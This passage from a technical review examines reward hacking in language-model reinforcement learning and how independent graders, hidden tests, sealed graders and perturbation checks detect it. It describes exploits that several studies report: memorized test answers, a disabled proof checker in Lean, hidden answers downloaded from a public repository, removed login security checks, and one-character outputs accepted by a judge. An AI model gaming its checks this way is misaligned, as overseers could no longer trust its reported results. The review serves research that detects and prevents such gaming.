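Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, take the opposite view and call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores a reward hacking gap. Their 30 tasks involve building large programs, such as a database. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of features that the specification already requires to work together. Agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Some of this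 was blatant cheating, including a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But a database that can join tables and group rows, yet fails when a query does both, may just have a bug. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would be expected if many of the failures came from lack of ability. The hidden tests are good at finding wrong programs, but the gap alone doesn't show that all the failures are reward hacking.

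Another approach is to write more tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* takes its stricter grader from MBPP+, an extended test suite for short Python problems. However, new tests can reject correct programs. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut accepted errors from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the acceptance of correct programs from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers considered this loss acceptable because manual inspection suggested that the original tests overlooked many of the problem's subtleties. Other generated tests were faulty because their inputs were so demanding that most correct programs ran out of time, or because the problem statement ruled those inputs out.

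Even sound tests may target the wrong mistakes if their writers have not seen the programs being graded. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tests written for individual submissions. The study examined 4,487 submissions that recent models had written and that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. An auditing model compared each submission with the task description and wrote tests for the requirements it seemed to violate. A test counted against the submission only if the submission failed it, a reference solution passed it, and a second model agreed that the task description required the behavior.

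By this standard, 34.4% of the submissions were wrong. The official tests for one task involving compressed snapshots checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. One submission shortened a valid file by cutting off its end, which corrupted it.

Yao and colleagues then tried SWE-ABS, a method that enlarges each test suite before seeing any submissions. On three of the benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the submissions that the individual audits had rejected. This figure treats TestJack's audits as correct, although a model made their final decisions. The difference is still large, and many of the failures they describe depend on how a particular program works, which nobody could have known before seeing it.

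### Sealing off the grader

Adding more tests doesn't help if the model can edit them or read the expected answers. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the agent's code runs under a restricted account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. The grading system also stops the agent's processes before computing the reward, and gives zero reward if the build fails, some tests do not run or time runs out.

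*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) further separates the grader from the model by running the grader in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that receives only the files the task lists as outputs. The system builds this list by running a reference solution and recording which files it changes. It then checks that a model can still solve the task, since a list missing a necessary file would make legitimate solutions fail.

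A sealed grader can also help separate attempted cheating from successful cheating. The system in *FrogNano* (2026) discards the agent's changes to test files covered by the hidden suite and replaces those files with the hidden versions. If the agent weakens one of those tests, the attempt is recorded as present but ineffective, because it could not have changed the reward. Counting attempts would therefore exaggerate the error in the reward curve.

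In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) traced known exploits through the systems that grade agents and worked out which ones various isolation measures would have blocked. Grading in a separate environment would have blocked most routes that relied on tampering or leaked answers. None of the measures fixed tests that were too weak to show that the agent had done the task.

Two of their examples got past an isolated grader. In one, the task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The agent submitted a file that switched off the essential part of the checking and then gave an invalid expression as the proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch but kept that setting, so it accepted the proof.

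In the other case, the agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Every answer was right, so checking the output could not have exposed the copying. Blocking internet access would have prevented this, but a task may legitimately need the internet.

### Comparison with a known solution

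Many coding tasks come with a reference solution, often the fix that the project's own developers wrote. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so running both on the same inputs is more useful than comparing their text. Rajan (2026) used such a check in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* to measure how often test suites accept wrong fixes.

The main experiment covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. A model solves a task by writing a patch (a change to the code) that passes the project's tests. Rajan gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. The attacker had to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

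A program then compared the changed lines in each passing patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments, and discarded patches that matched. Next, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the bug report described. Rajan ran this script twice on the reference fix, dropping any input whose results differed between the two runs, and once on each patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a remaining input.

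With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One patch, meant to fix how the Django web framework handled a type of binary data, returned the word "memoryview" whatever the data contained. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% of tasks were hackable across three runs. The tests were the same in both cases, so the percentage depends partly on the attacker.

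Comparing patches with the reference fix removed some false alarms. On three tasks, Sonnet 4's only passing patches were the correct fix, and counting those tasks would have raised the first figure to 28.6%. When Rajan withheld the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. A model instructed to cheat may still solve the problem, especially if the solution is short or the model remembers it. Without the excerpt, the rate of hackable tasks fell to 32.0%.

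A difference from the reference isn't always a mistake, though. Yao and colleagues explain that a reference solution includes choices the task leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message, so plain comparison penalizes valid alternatives. When Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks also came from only two projects, and the attacker, which had seen part of the answer and been told to avoid it, was not much like a model in training.

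Rajan's check of actual training data is more relevant here. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, had released records of the agent runs used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. It kept only runs whose patches passed the tests. This was not reinforcement learning, but the tests acted as a reward by selecting what the model would learn from. Rajan left out patches whose text matched the reference fix, then ran 873 of the others to compare their behavior with that of the reference fixes. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the bug report described.

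Running the code showed those differences but not whether they mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 19.4% and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. One checked for the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login system. A second model, which had not seen the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 patches wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. No person labeled any of these cases. The reviewing models and the one that wrote the test inputs also belonged to the same family, so they may miss some of the same errors.

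The reference can be wrong too. In 15 of the differences that the first review judged harmless, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

The result can change greatly depending on how strictly the last reviewer judges differences from the reference. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing submissions. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and found that 542 of them, about 40%, differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models screened these and a third review applied strict criteria, which left only 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. The submissions and rules were different, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Still, the similarity between 40% and 43.5% suggests that the two audits disagree mainly about which differences make a program wrong. Accuracy curves based on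 the two audits would look very different.

Rajan also asked a model to write tests that would block the exploits found on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 new tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference fix, 65 failed (61.9%). Those that Rajan examined closely had simple bugs, such as importing a module from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behavior. If these tests had gone into a stricter grader unchecked, it would have rejected correct work, and accuracy would have wrongly appeared to lag behind the reward. Running each test on the reference fix catches this kind of mistake without requiring any judgment.

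A known solution can also be used to test the grader itself. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, to test whether the graders would reject them. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the best solutions were replaced with "not a number". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly recommends feeding a grader deliberately awkward responses before training begins. This can find a loophole before any model learns it, but someone still has to grade the model's later responses to find out whether it discovered a different one.

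### Judging models

A language model can assess things that tests miss, such as the reasoning behind an answer, and can grade problems that have no reference solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to independently grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

In EvilGenie, judging models identified cheating better than hidden tests did. The judges read the problem and the final program, then classified the program as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. For two of the agents, excluding problems with defective tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to the judges' classifications, and they used only a judge and a check for edited test files when they later compared more models.

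The sample contained only 12 positive cases, and people mostly reviewed solutions that at least one detection method had flagged. A hack that no method flagged would probably not have been counted, so "missed no known case" is a fairly weak claim. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench, where a patch may affect a large codebase.

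Judges did badly at predicting what code would do. Rajan discarded new tests that visibly failed on the reference fix, then asked a judge whether each remaining test would block the exploit it targeted. Running the code gave a clear result for 42 of the judge's yes answers, and 16 of those were wrong because the exploit passed the new test. In an earlier version of the procedure, which did not check tests against the reference fix, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one of those repairs.

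A judge can also fail because it lacks evidence. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, it classified 36% of runs correctly. Their full system, which also had records of what reached the grader, was correct on 96% of the runs for which it gave a verdict.

These results are consistent with each other, because a judge can see a list of hard-coded answers by reading the program, but may have to trace the code carefully to work out how a patch handles an unusual input. Rajan advises running the code wherever that can settle the question, so that the judge only has to decide whether the task required a particular behavior.

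Using a panel of judge models reduces the influence of one model's odd verdicts, but judges with similar training can all make the same mistake. Their agreement is some evidence that the criteria are clear, though it can't replace a sample of cases where the right verdict is known.

### Changing the problem

The last approach alters a problem in a way that should not affect a sound solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples. In a small version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model could instead write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which fits the examples without stating a rule.

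The ordinary grader applies the answer to the examples and checks the directions, so it accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues add a second check, called isomorphic perturbation testing. It renames train0 and train1 as t1 and t2, renames their cars as well, and keeps the colors and relationships the same. The grader then applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 anymore. Since only the names changed, an answer that passes the first check and fails the second must depend on the names.

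Some models phrased the list as a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through the eastbound trains. A hurried reader might accept this as a general rule, but it fails when the cars are renamed.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 produced four such shortcuts, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with RLVR produced none. They conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models they tested produced no shortcuts despite RLVR training.

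Their controlled experiment is better evidence that the grader matters. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps with the same settings, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renamed check. In the run rewarded with the ordinary check, both scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run rewarded with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

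As in Countdown-Code, both checks graded the same answers, so this is a grader gap. There was only one run of each kind, on one family of puzzles. In the second run, the renamed check determined the reward, so it was no longer independent. The near-zero gap shows that the model hadn't learned to rely on names, but not that it had found the intended rules, because a long list of exceptions based on colors and lengths would also pass after renaming.

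The same idea works for programs if a grader can compute the right answer to the altered problem. *Multi-step SWE* includes tasks whose official tests are public, so an agent could store the expected outputs. Its graders therefore also run modified tests. In tests of Ethereum blockchain software, for example, they change the account balances. For speed tests, they generate new inputs during grading and use different inputs to check correctness and measure speed, so a program can't save its answers during the first check and return them during the second. For a contest math problem, someone would have to change the numbers and solve it again, and a small change can make it much easier or harder.

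## Does a gap mean reward hacking, overfitting or a measurement difference?

The gap between training reward and held-out accuracy can have several causes. To separate them, developers can use one checkpoint to sample responses to training and held-out problems under identical settings, then grade every response with both the training grader and the independent grader. This gives four scores, one for each combination of problem set and grader. The table shows an invented example from late in a training run, where each score is the fraction of responses accepted.

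| | Training grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Held-out problems | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The usual two curves would show only 0.80 and 0.54, a total gap of 0.26. Along the top row, changing the grader but keeping the same responses lowers the score by 0.18, which is the grader gap. Down the right-hand column, changing the problems but keeping the same grader lowers it by a further 0.08, which is the generalization gap. Most of the total gap therefore comes from the training grader.

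Going down the left-hand column first gives a slightly different split, with a generalization gap of 0.10 and a grader gap of 0.16. The splits differ by 0.02 because the grader gap is slightly larger on training problems than on held-out ones. If it were much larger on training problems, that might mean the model had memorized the expected outputs of particular training tests, which is both reward hacking and overfitting. A trick that works on any problem would produce a similar grader gap in both rows.

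### Comparing with step 0

A gap at step 0 must have a cause other than overfitting or reward hacking, such as harder held-out problems or a grader that is lenient toward ordinary responses. Training has not started, so the model has learned nothing from either set of problems and has not adapted to the grader.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at step 0 the training grader gave 0.45 on training problems and 0.42 on held-out problems, while the independent grader gave 0.43 and 0.40. The grader gap then grew from 0.02 to 0.18 during the run, and the generalization gap grew from 0.03 to 0.08. Training reward rose by 0.35, but accuracy measured by the independent grader rose by only 0.19 on the same problems and 0.14 on held-out ones.

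Suppose instead that on training problems the reward had started at 0.45 and the independent grade at 0.27. The gap between graders would then have been 0.18 all along, and the model would have improved by 0.35 by either grader's scores. The reward would overstate the model's accuracy but not its improvement, a pattern that weak test suites can produce in coding runs.

Even when the gap is constant, the training grader may be accepting a larger share of wrong responses, because a more accurate model produces fewer of them. If the grader never rejects correct responses, it accepted 18 of every 73 wrong responses at the start of this second example (25%) and 18 of every 38 at the end (47%). Perhaps the tests for some problems accept almost anything and all the improvement came on other problems, or perhaps the model's wrong responses became more likely to pass. Breaking the gap down by problem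 would help to distinguish these explanations.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a growing gap in models trained on open-ended questions with rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. In a medical run, a proxy score and an independent gold score on a separate benchmark rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. The widening is the best evidence of hacking here, because a stricter gold grader could explain part of the original 29 points.

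Between steps 400 and 600 of the same run, training reward averaged 98.0% and the gold score averaged 28.2%, a gap of almost 70 points. About 40 of those points came from the difference between the two graders on the benchmark. The other 30 or so came from switching from the training questions to the benchmark questions, which may simply have been harder.

### Tricks that carry over to new problems

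A small difference between training and held-out reward does not rule out reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on contest-style math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that determined the reward. They randomly split the problems into training and held-out halves, and independently checked final answers against reference answers.

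On the held-out problems, the judge's reward rose while accuracy fell. A run rewarded by the answer checker itself reached a higher peak held-out accuracy (77.3% against 72.6%) but had a larger gap between training and held-out reward. The judge-rewarded run probably had the smaller gap because a persuasive style, unlike a memorized answer, carries over to new problems.

### Gaps under a single grader

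In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny. Each Dafny program comes with a formal specification, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it on every possible input. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0.1 if it only compiled. The same verifier graded the model's programs for 618 training problems and 265 held-out ones.

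| Step | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The two rewards were almost equal at step 430 and 0.21 apart at step 500. Tan attributes this gap to overfitting, which is plausible because the model had gone through the training problems about 13 times by then. But the fall in held-out reward is fairly weak evidence. Step 430 had the best result of roughly 100 checks, so its score was probably high partly by chance. The standard error is also about 0.03, with one response to each of 265 problems. The training figures may be noisy too, because each step used only 16 problems.

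This run also involved reward hacking, which Tan found only by reading the responses to five held-out problems at each check. The model was exploiting poor specifications. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Because these shortcuts worked on held-out problems, they could raise both training and held-out reward without creating a gap between them.

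Tan then filtered out problems with weak or leaky specifications and trained again. Held-out reward reached 0.247 at step 120 but fell to 0.097 at step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model was getting worse even on the problems it was trained on. That suggests the training process failed, which the gap alone would not have shown.

Overfitting to particular problems requires repeating them. The model answers each new problem before any update has used it, so reward from the first pass through the data is effectively a held-out score, unless the data contain near-duplicates. A gap that appears during the first pass probably has another cause.

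This affects how to read a result in *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen math models on different selections of problems and compared final training reward with accuracy on standard tests. The correlation between the two was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages for seven selections. Training on one selection ended with a reward of only 0.265 but gave the highest average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training on another reached a reward of 0.775 but gave slightly lower accuracy on AIME than training on randomly chosen problems.

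The runs on the main selections covered only about 58% of their problems, so memorization can hardly explain the mismatch. A low reward mostly meant that a selection was hard for the model. The result is a good reason not to choose training data by the reward it produces, but it comes from comparing separate runs and doesn't show whether reward and accuracy diverge within a single run. The differences in accuracy were also modest. The low-reward selection beat random selection by 2.0 points on GSM8K, and its results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across five runs.

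*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, similarly reports that, in the team's experience, final training reward often has little correlation with validation accuracy. The team takes this as a sign of overfitting but gives no figures. Their reward also differs from accuracy for reasons unrelated to overfitting, including length penalties and the removal of some problems.

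Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for overfitting by changing the training method. Every ten steps, they took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training, kept only its largest component, a rank-1 matrix (one whose rows are all multiples of a single row), and continued training from there. Ordinary GRPO reached much higher training reward than this version but only marginally higher test accuracy, both with a Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and with a Llama model on GSM8K.

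The paper calls this pattern implicit reward overfitting, meaning that part of the ordinary run's reward came from learning that did not carry over to the test. The hypothesis is reasonable, but resetting the weights every ten steps could lower training reward for other reasons, and the model could not have memorized problems it saw only once. The simplified models also did noticeably worse on a safety benchmark, so the discarded components were not just noise.

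*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the missing scores matter. It compares agents trained to operate computer applications with either hand-written rules or a judging model as the reward, and uses the rules to measure success in both cases. With one Qwen model, the rule-trained agents succeeded on 56.2% of training tasks and 30.2% of test tasks, and the judge-trained agents on 48.9% and 31.6%. Averaged over two models and three kinds of application, the judge-trained agents' success rate on test tasks was 3.3 percentage points higher, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors.

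The rule-trained agents had an advantage on the training tasks but not on new ones. They may have overfitted to the training tasks or found mistakes in the rules for those tasks. The rules were their training grader, so only an independent grader could distinguish between these explanations. Each application also had just 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and some of the drop may come from harder test tasks.

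### Progress after training accuracy levels off

Held-out accuracy can also keep rising after training accuracy has reached its maximum. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model on a single problem, copied to fill each batch. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems gave.

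Training accuracy leveled off near 100% before step 100. With one training problem, the average over six math benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and with a different training problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem degenerated into multilingual gibberish mixed with a correct calculation, but its responses to test problems remained readable and accurate.

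A model can therefore keep learning after its reward curve flattens. Even at 99% accuracy, an occasional failure in a group of responses gives GRPO a learning signal. Wang and colleagues also added a term to the objective that encourages varied responses. Training with that term alone, with no reward for correct answers, improved MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points. They attribute part of the gains from training on many single problems, and on the full dataset, to better answer formatting rather than better mathematics.

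One of their training problems has a reference answer of 12.8, but the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its responses and 12.8 in 6.3%, so the grader was rejecting most of the good answers. By the end of training, the model answered 12.8. Under a strict independent grader, the grader gap on this problem would have been nearly 100 points, yet held-out accuracy had roughly doubled.

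This kind of continued improvement may occur only with very small training sets. Wang and colleagues found that with 1,209 training problems, test performance started to drop before training accuracy leveled off.

### Differences in measurement

A program has to find the answer in a response before checking it. A small 2026 experiment with GSM8K compared three ways of finding the answer, using the same 500 responses from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was 38.4% when the right number could appear anywhere in the response, 26.6% when only the last number counted, and 9.2% when the number had to be inside the requested answer tags. A language model that read each response judged 28.0% of them correct.

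If the reward uses one of these rules and the held-out test uses another, a gap of 10 or 20 points can appear before training starts. The gap can then change as the model learns the format. When the researcher rewarded correct answers inside tags, accuracy under that rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, and use of the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy measured by the last number rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so nearly all the apparent progress was in formatting.

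Temperature also affected the result. Another run rewarded the model when its last number was right. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% with the same random sampling as in training, but fell from 46% to 32% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The run therefore looks like a success or a failure depending on the decoding method. This reversal might not happen again, because the fall amounts to only seven answers out of 50 and the researcher trained each model with only one random seed. The comparison of extraction rules is more dependable because it used one fixed set of responses.

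Larger models also have to learn response formats. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 after one pass through the training data, depending on the kind of training. They differed mostly because some runs had learned the expected format sooner. By the fifth pass, the runs had similar coding and math scores.

Length limits change the reward directly. DAPO gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so even without length penalties, an average reward of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy. Responses longer than 16,384 tokens lose up to one point as they approach the limit of 20,480, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5. If the held-out test has no such penalty, or allows longer responses, accuracy can rise while the reward stays flat. Cutting responses off can also interfere with learning. The AIME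 score of DAPO's basic setup rose from 30% to 36% when truncated responses were excluded from training.

DAPO's removal of problems on which all 16 responses get the same verdict also distorts the average reward. Tan gives the probability that a problem survives this kind of filter, for a model that solves it with probability $p_x$ and writes $K$ responses:

$$1 - p_x^K - (1-p_x)^K$$

With 16 responses per problem, filtering almost always keeps a problem the model solves half the time, but it removes one the model solves 95% of the time in 44% of attempts, because all 16 responses are correct. An average taken after filtering therefore leaves out many of the model's successes. In an invented example with 100 problems, the model at first always solves 40, never solves 30, and solves the other 30 half the time, for an accuracy of 55%. Later it always solves 60, never solves 20, and solves the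 other 20 half the time, for an accuracy of 70%. The average after filtering is about 50% both times, because only the problems the model solves half the time remain.

A curriculum, which brings in harder problems as the model improves, can flatten the reward in the same way. Scoring a fixed sample of training problems at every checkpoint, with no filtering or penalties and with the same settings as the held-out test, avoids this problem.

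A training grader that rejects correct answers can make a harmless change look like reward hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at step 0 the grader wrongly rejects 12 of every 100 responses and wrongly accepts 2, for a grader gap of −0.10. The model then learns the required format, and the grader stops rejecting its correct answers but still accepts 2 wrong ones. The gap rises by 0.12 to +0.02, even though the grader accepts no more wrong answers than before. Anyone tracking the grader gap should therefore count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately.

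Some gaps arise by chance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the gap between a model's expected reward on all problems and its measured reward on the training problems into two parts. The extrinsic error comes from having a limited set of problems, and the intrinsic error comes from sampling only a few responses to each. Sampling more responses per problem reduces only the intrinsic error.

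The same reasoning applies to a held-out test. With 30 problems, as on AIME, a score of 54% has a standard error of up to 9 points, no matter how many responses the model writes to each problem. The generalization gap of 0.08 in the first invented example would then mean very little. With 1,000 problems, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points. The grader gap is usually less noisy, because both graders mark the same responses.

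### Problems that all four scores miss

Wrong responses that both graders accept raise all four scores and leave the gaps unchanged. Suppose that in the first example, both graders accept 10 wrong responses out of every 100, on both training and held-out problems. True accuracy would be 0.52 on training problems and 0.44 on held-out problems, instead of 0.62 and 0.54. The training grader would overstate accuracy on training problems by 0.28, although the measured grader gap is 0.18. In Tan's first run, a second verifier checking programs against the same weak specifications would have accepted the same wrong programs.

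Overfitting looks smaller than it is when held-out problems have leaked into the training data. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.62 on training problems and 0.45 on new ones, but a quarter of the held-out problems also appeared in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its held-out score would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so the generalization gap would appear to be 0.03 when it is really 0.17. If the model saw the leaked problems before reinforcement learning began, its held-out score would also be too high at step 0, so comparing with the start of training would not reveal the leak. Testing the model on problems written after its training data was collected could reveal the leak.

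## What has the comparison shown in math and science runs?

The grader gap is easiest to measure in mathematics, because a strong model can usually tell whether two final answers match. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues tracked the gap through training for several graders. In one run, the model earned rewards by answering "{".

The researchers began with a fixed set of 8,000 responses to problems from four math datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked its labels on 1,000 responses, including some to science questions. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

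Three popular rule-based graders erred almost entirely by rejecting correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. The simplest grader, which mostly compares strings, accepted only 78% of the correct answers on the hardest dataset. The graders also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

Huang and colleagues built hybrid graders, in which a language model checks only the answers that rules reject, because a model can match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six math benchmarks. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.0 when trained with rules alone and 57.3 when a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was added as the second stage.

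### The run that ended in braces

Fine-tuning that small model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading then improved its grading of ordinary responses. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

During training with this grader, GPT-4o's independent score stayed close to the training reward until about step 450. The reward then jumped, but GPT-4o's score did not, and toward the end of the run it dropped steeply, along with benchmark accuracy.

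The model had stopped solving problems. Most of the responses the grader wrongly accepted were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. For example, when asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, the model answered "{". The grader wrote that the brace meant the set {0.3} and that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number, and it accepted the answer.

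The best checkpoint of this run, which came before the collapse, scored 55.6, slightly above the 55.0 for rules alone. Best-checkpoint scores leave out everything after the peak, so comparing only these two would miss the harm done by the fine-tuned grader.

Two more datasets gave similar results. On a harder set of math problems, reward and GPT-4o's score separated at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5, against 58.7 with rules. On general science questions, the two measures separated at about step 200, and the gap reached roughly 0.2. The science model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% with rules. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the growing gap is better evidence of hacking than these scores.

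GPT-4o also makes grading errors. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which it accepted single symbols and stock openings as correct 14.6% of the time on average. The kappa of 0.93 was measured on ordinary responses, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o grades braces. But if GPT-4o accepted some of the braces, true accuracy fell even further than the GPT-4o curve shows.

### Accuracy before training and resistance during it

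Fine-tuning made the small grader model more accurate but also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including gibberish and statements such as "the answer is correct". The grader accepted 12.3% of them before fine-tuning and 18.8% after. Its fine-tuning examples were real attempts at math problems, which may explain why it did not learn to reject worthless answers such as a single brace.

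xVerify, a grader that gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted only 0.4% in its 3-billion-parameter version. When Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify, the gap between reward and GPT-4o's score stayed below 0.004 at all seven reported checkpoints, and the AIME score reached its highest value, 21.7%, at the last one.

They suggest that a strange answer can steer written reasoning, as happened with the set {0.3}. That is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. xVerify's size does not explain the difference, since a version with half a billion parameters accepted only 0.1% of the worthless answers.

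xVerify was also one of the more accurate graders on ordinary responses, so accuracy and resistance can go together. The trouble is that a test of one does not measure the other. Even the test with worthless answers was an imperfect guide to training. The small model accepted 23.6% of near-empty answers before fine-tuning, yet the run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw.

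Chance may also affect whether a run exploits its grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a different judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Huang and colleagues' clean run with xVerify is encouraging, but a single run could easily be clean even if half of all runs would exploit the grader.

### Rewarding the majority answer

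A developer with no reference answers can reward the responses that match a model's most common final answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling 32 responses to each problem and giving a reward of 1 to those that matched.

On two of three training sets, training without reference answers reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out contest problems as training with them. On the third and hardest set, accuracy initially rose just as fast, but it peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then collapsed, while training with reference answers kept producing gains. The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

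Giving the same final answer every time is the best possible strategy under this reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted this strategy on science questions. The paper reproduces two of its responses from step 846. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer and earn full reward. The model could still do the science, but its final answers no longer reflected its working.

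Shafayat and colleagues found that reference answers for just 1% of the training problems were enough to choose a stopping point near the run's peak accuracy. Training was also more stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Because those answers vary from problem to problem, the model can no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer every time.

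*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, on any single problem, this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Training on one problem alone would therefore only make the model more confident, so the early success needs explaining as much as the collapse does.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the batch matters more than any single problem in it. Every problem in a batch changes the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own responses account for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. So a wrong majority answer does little damage unless it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong answers.

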